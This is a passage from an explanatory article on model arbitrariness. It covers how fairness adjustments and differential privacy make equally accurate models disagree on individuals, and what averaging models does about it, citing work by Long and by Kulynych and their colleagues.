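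An extra requirement can increase disagreement between models, even though it rules some out. Suppose the most accurate cut-off for a test score is 0, but it leaves too large a gap between two groups. Either raising or lowering the cut-off fixes this, and each reduces accuracy by the same amount. There are now two best models instead of one, and people who score between the two new cut-offs pass under one and fail under the other.

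The effect on stability depends on the method. On data from Brazil's college entrance exam, adjustments cut the average gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy from 67% to 66%. Two of the methods made scores more stable for half of the students and much less stable for the other half. A third method produced models that agreed on 90% of students.

Long and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of several adjusted models. Averaging 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on the American data made the least stable scores about as stable as they were before the adjustment. The gap between groups stayed small, although this is not guaranteed in every case.

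They also prove that the chance of two such averages differing by at least ν for a given person is no more than

4 × e^(−ν²m ÷ 2)

where m is the number of models in each average. For a difference of 0.1, it takes about 880 models to bring this limit below 5%, so the experiments are better evidence for small ensembles than the proof is. Long and colleagues also changed only the seed. As in the lender example, averaging can't remove the luck of which people are in the training data.

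### When privacy protection adds arbitrariness

Some developers train models on medical or financial records with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell from the model whether a particular person's record was in the data. Kulynych and colleagues found that stronger privacy always led to more disagreement between models trained on the same records.

One example is a 56-year-old patient with a malignant breast tumour. With weak privacy protection, about five in six models correctly classified the tumour as malignant. With strong protection, only 58% did. Disagreement can rise even when overall accuracy barely changes. In artificial data, models went from full agreement to being nearly evenly split on some cases when accuracy fell by one percentage point.

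The effect can also differ between groups. In a model that predicted couples' choice of contraception, predictions were less stable for people under 30 than for those aged 30 to 40. The gap between age groups narrowed as privacy became stronger, but only because everyone's predictions moved closer to a coin flip. A developer who checked only for differences between groups would have mistaken this for an improvement.

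Kulynych and colleagues recommend measuring disagreement in each group before using such a model. This is hard to do because the privacy guarantee covers one training run, and training many versions on the same records weakens it. Discarding the less accurate versions, as the second step of the test requires, also weakens it. Averaging many models would have the same effect, since each extra version can reveal a little more about the people in the data.
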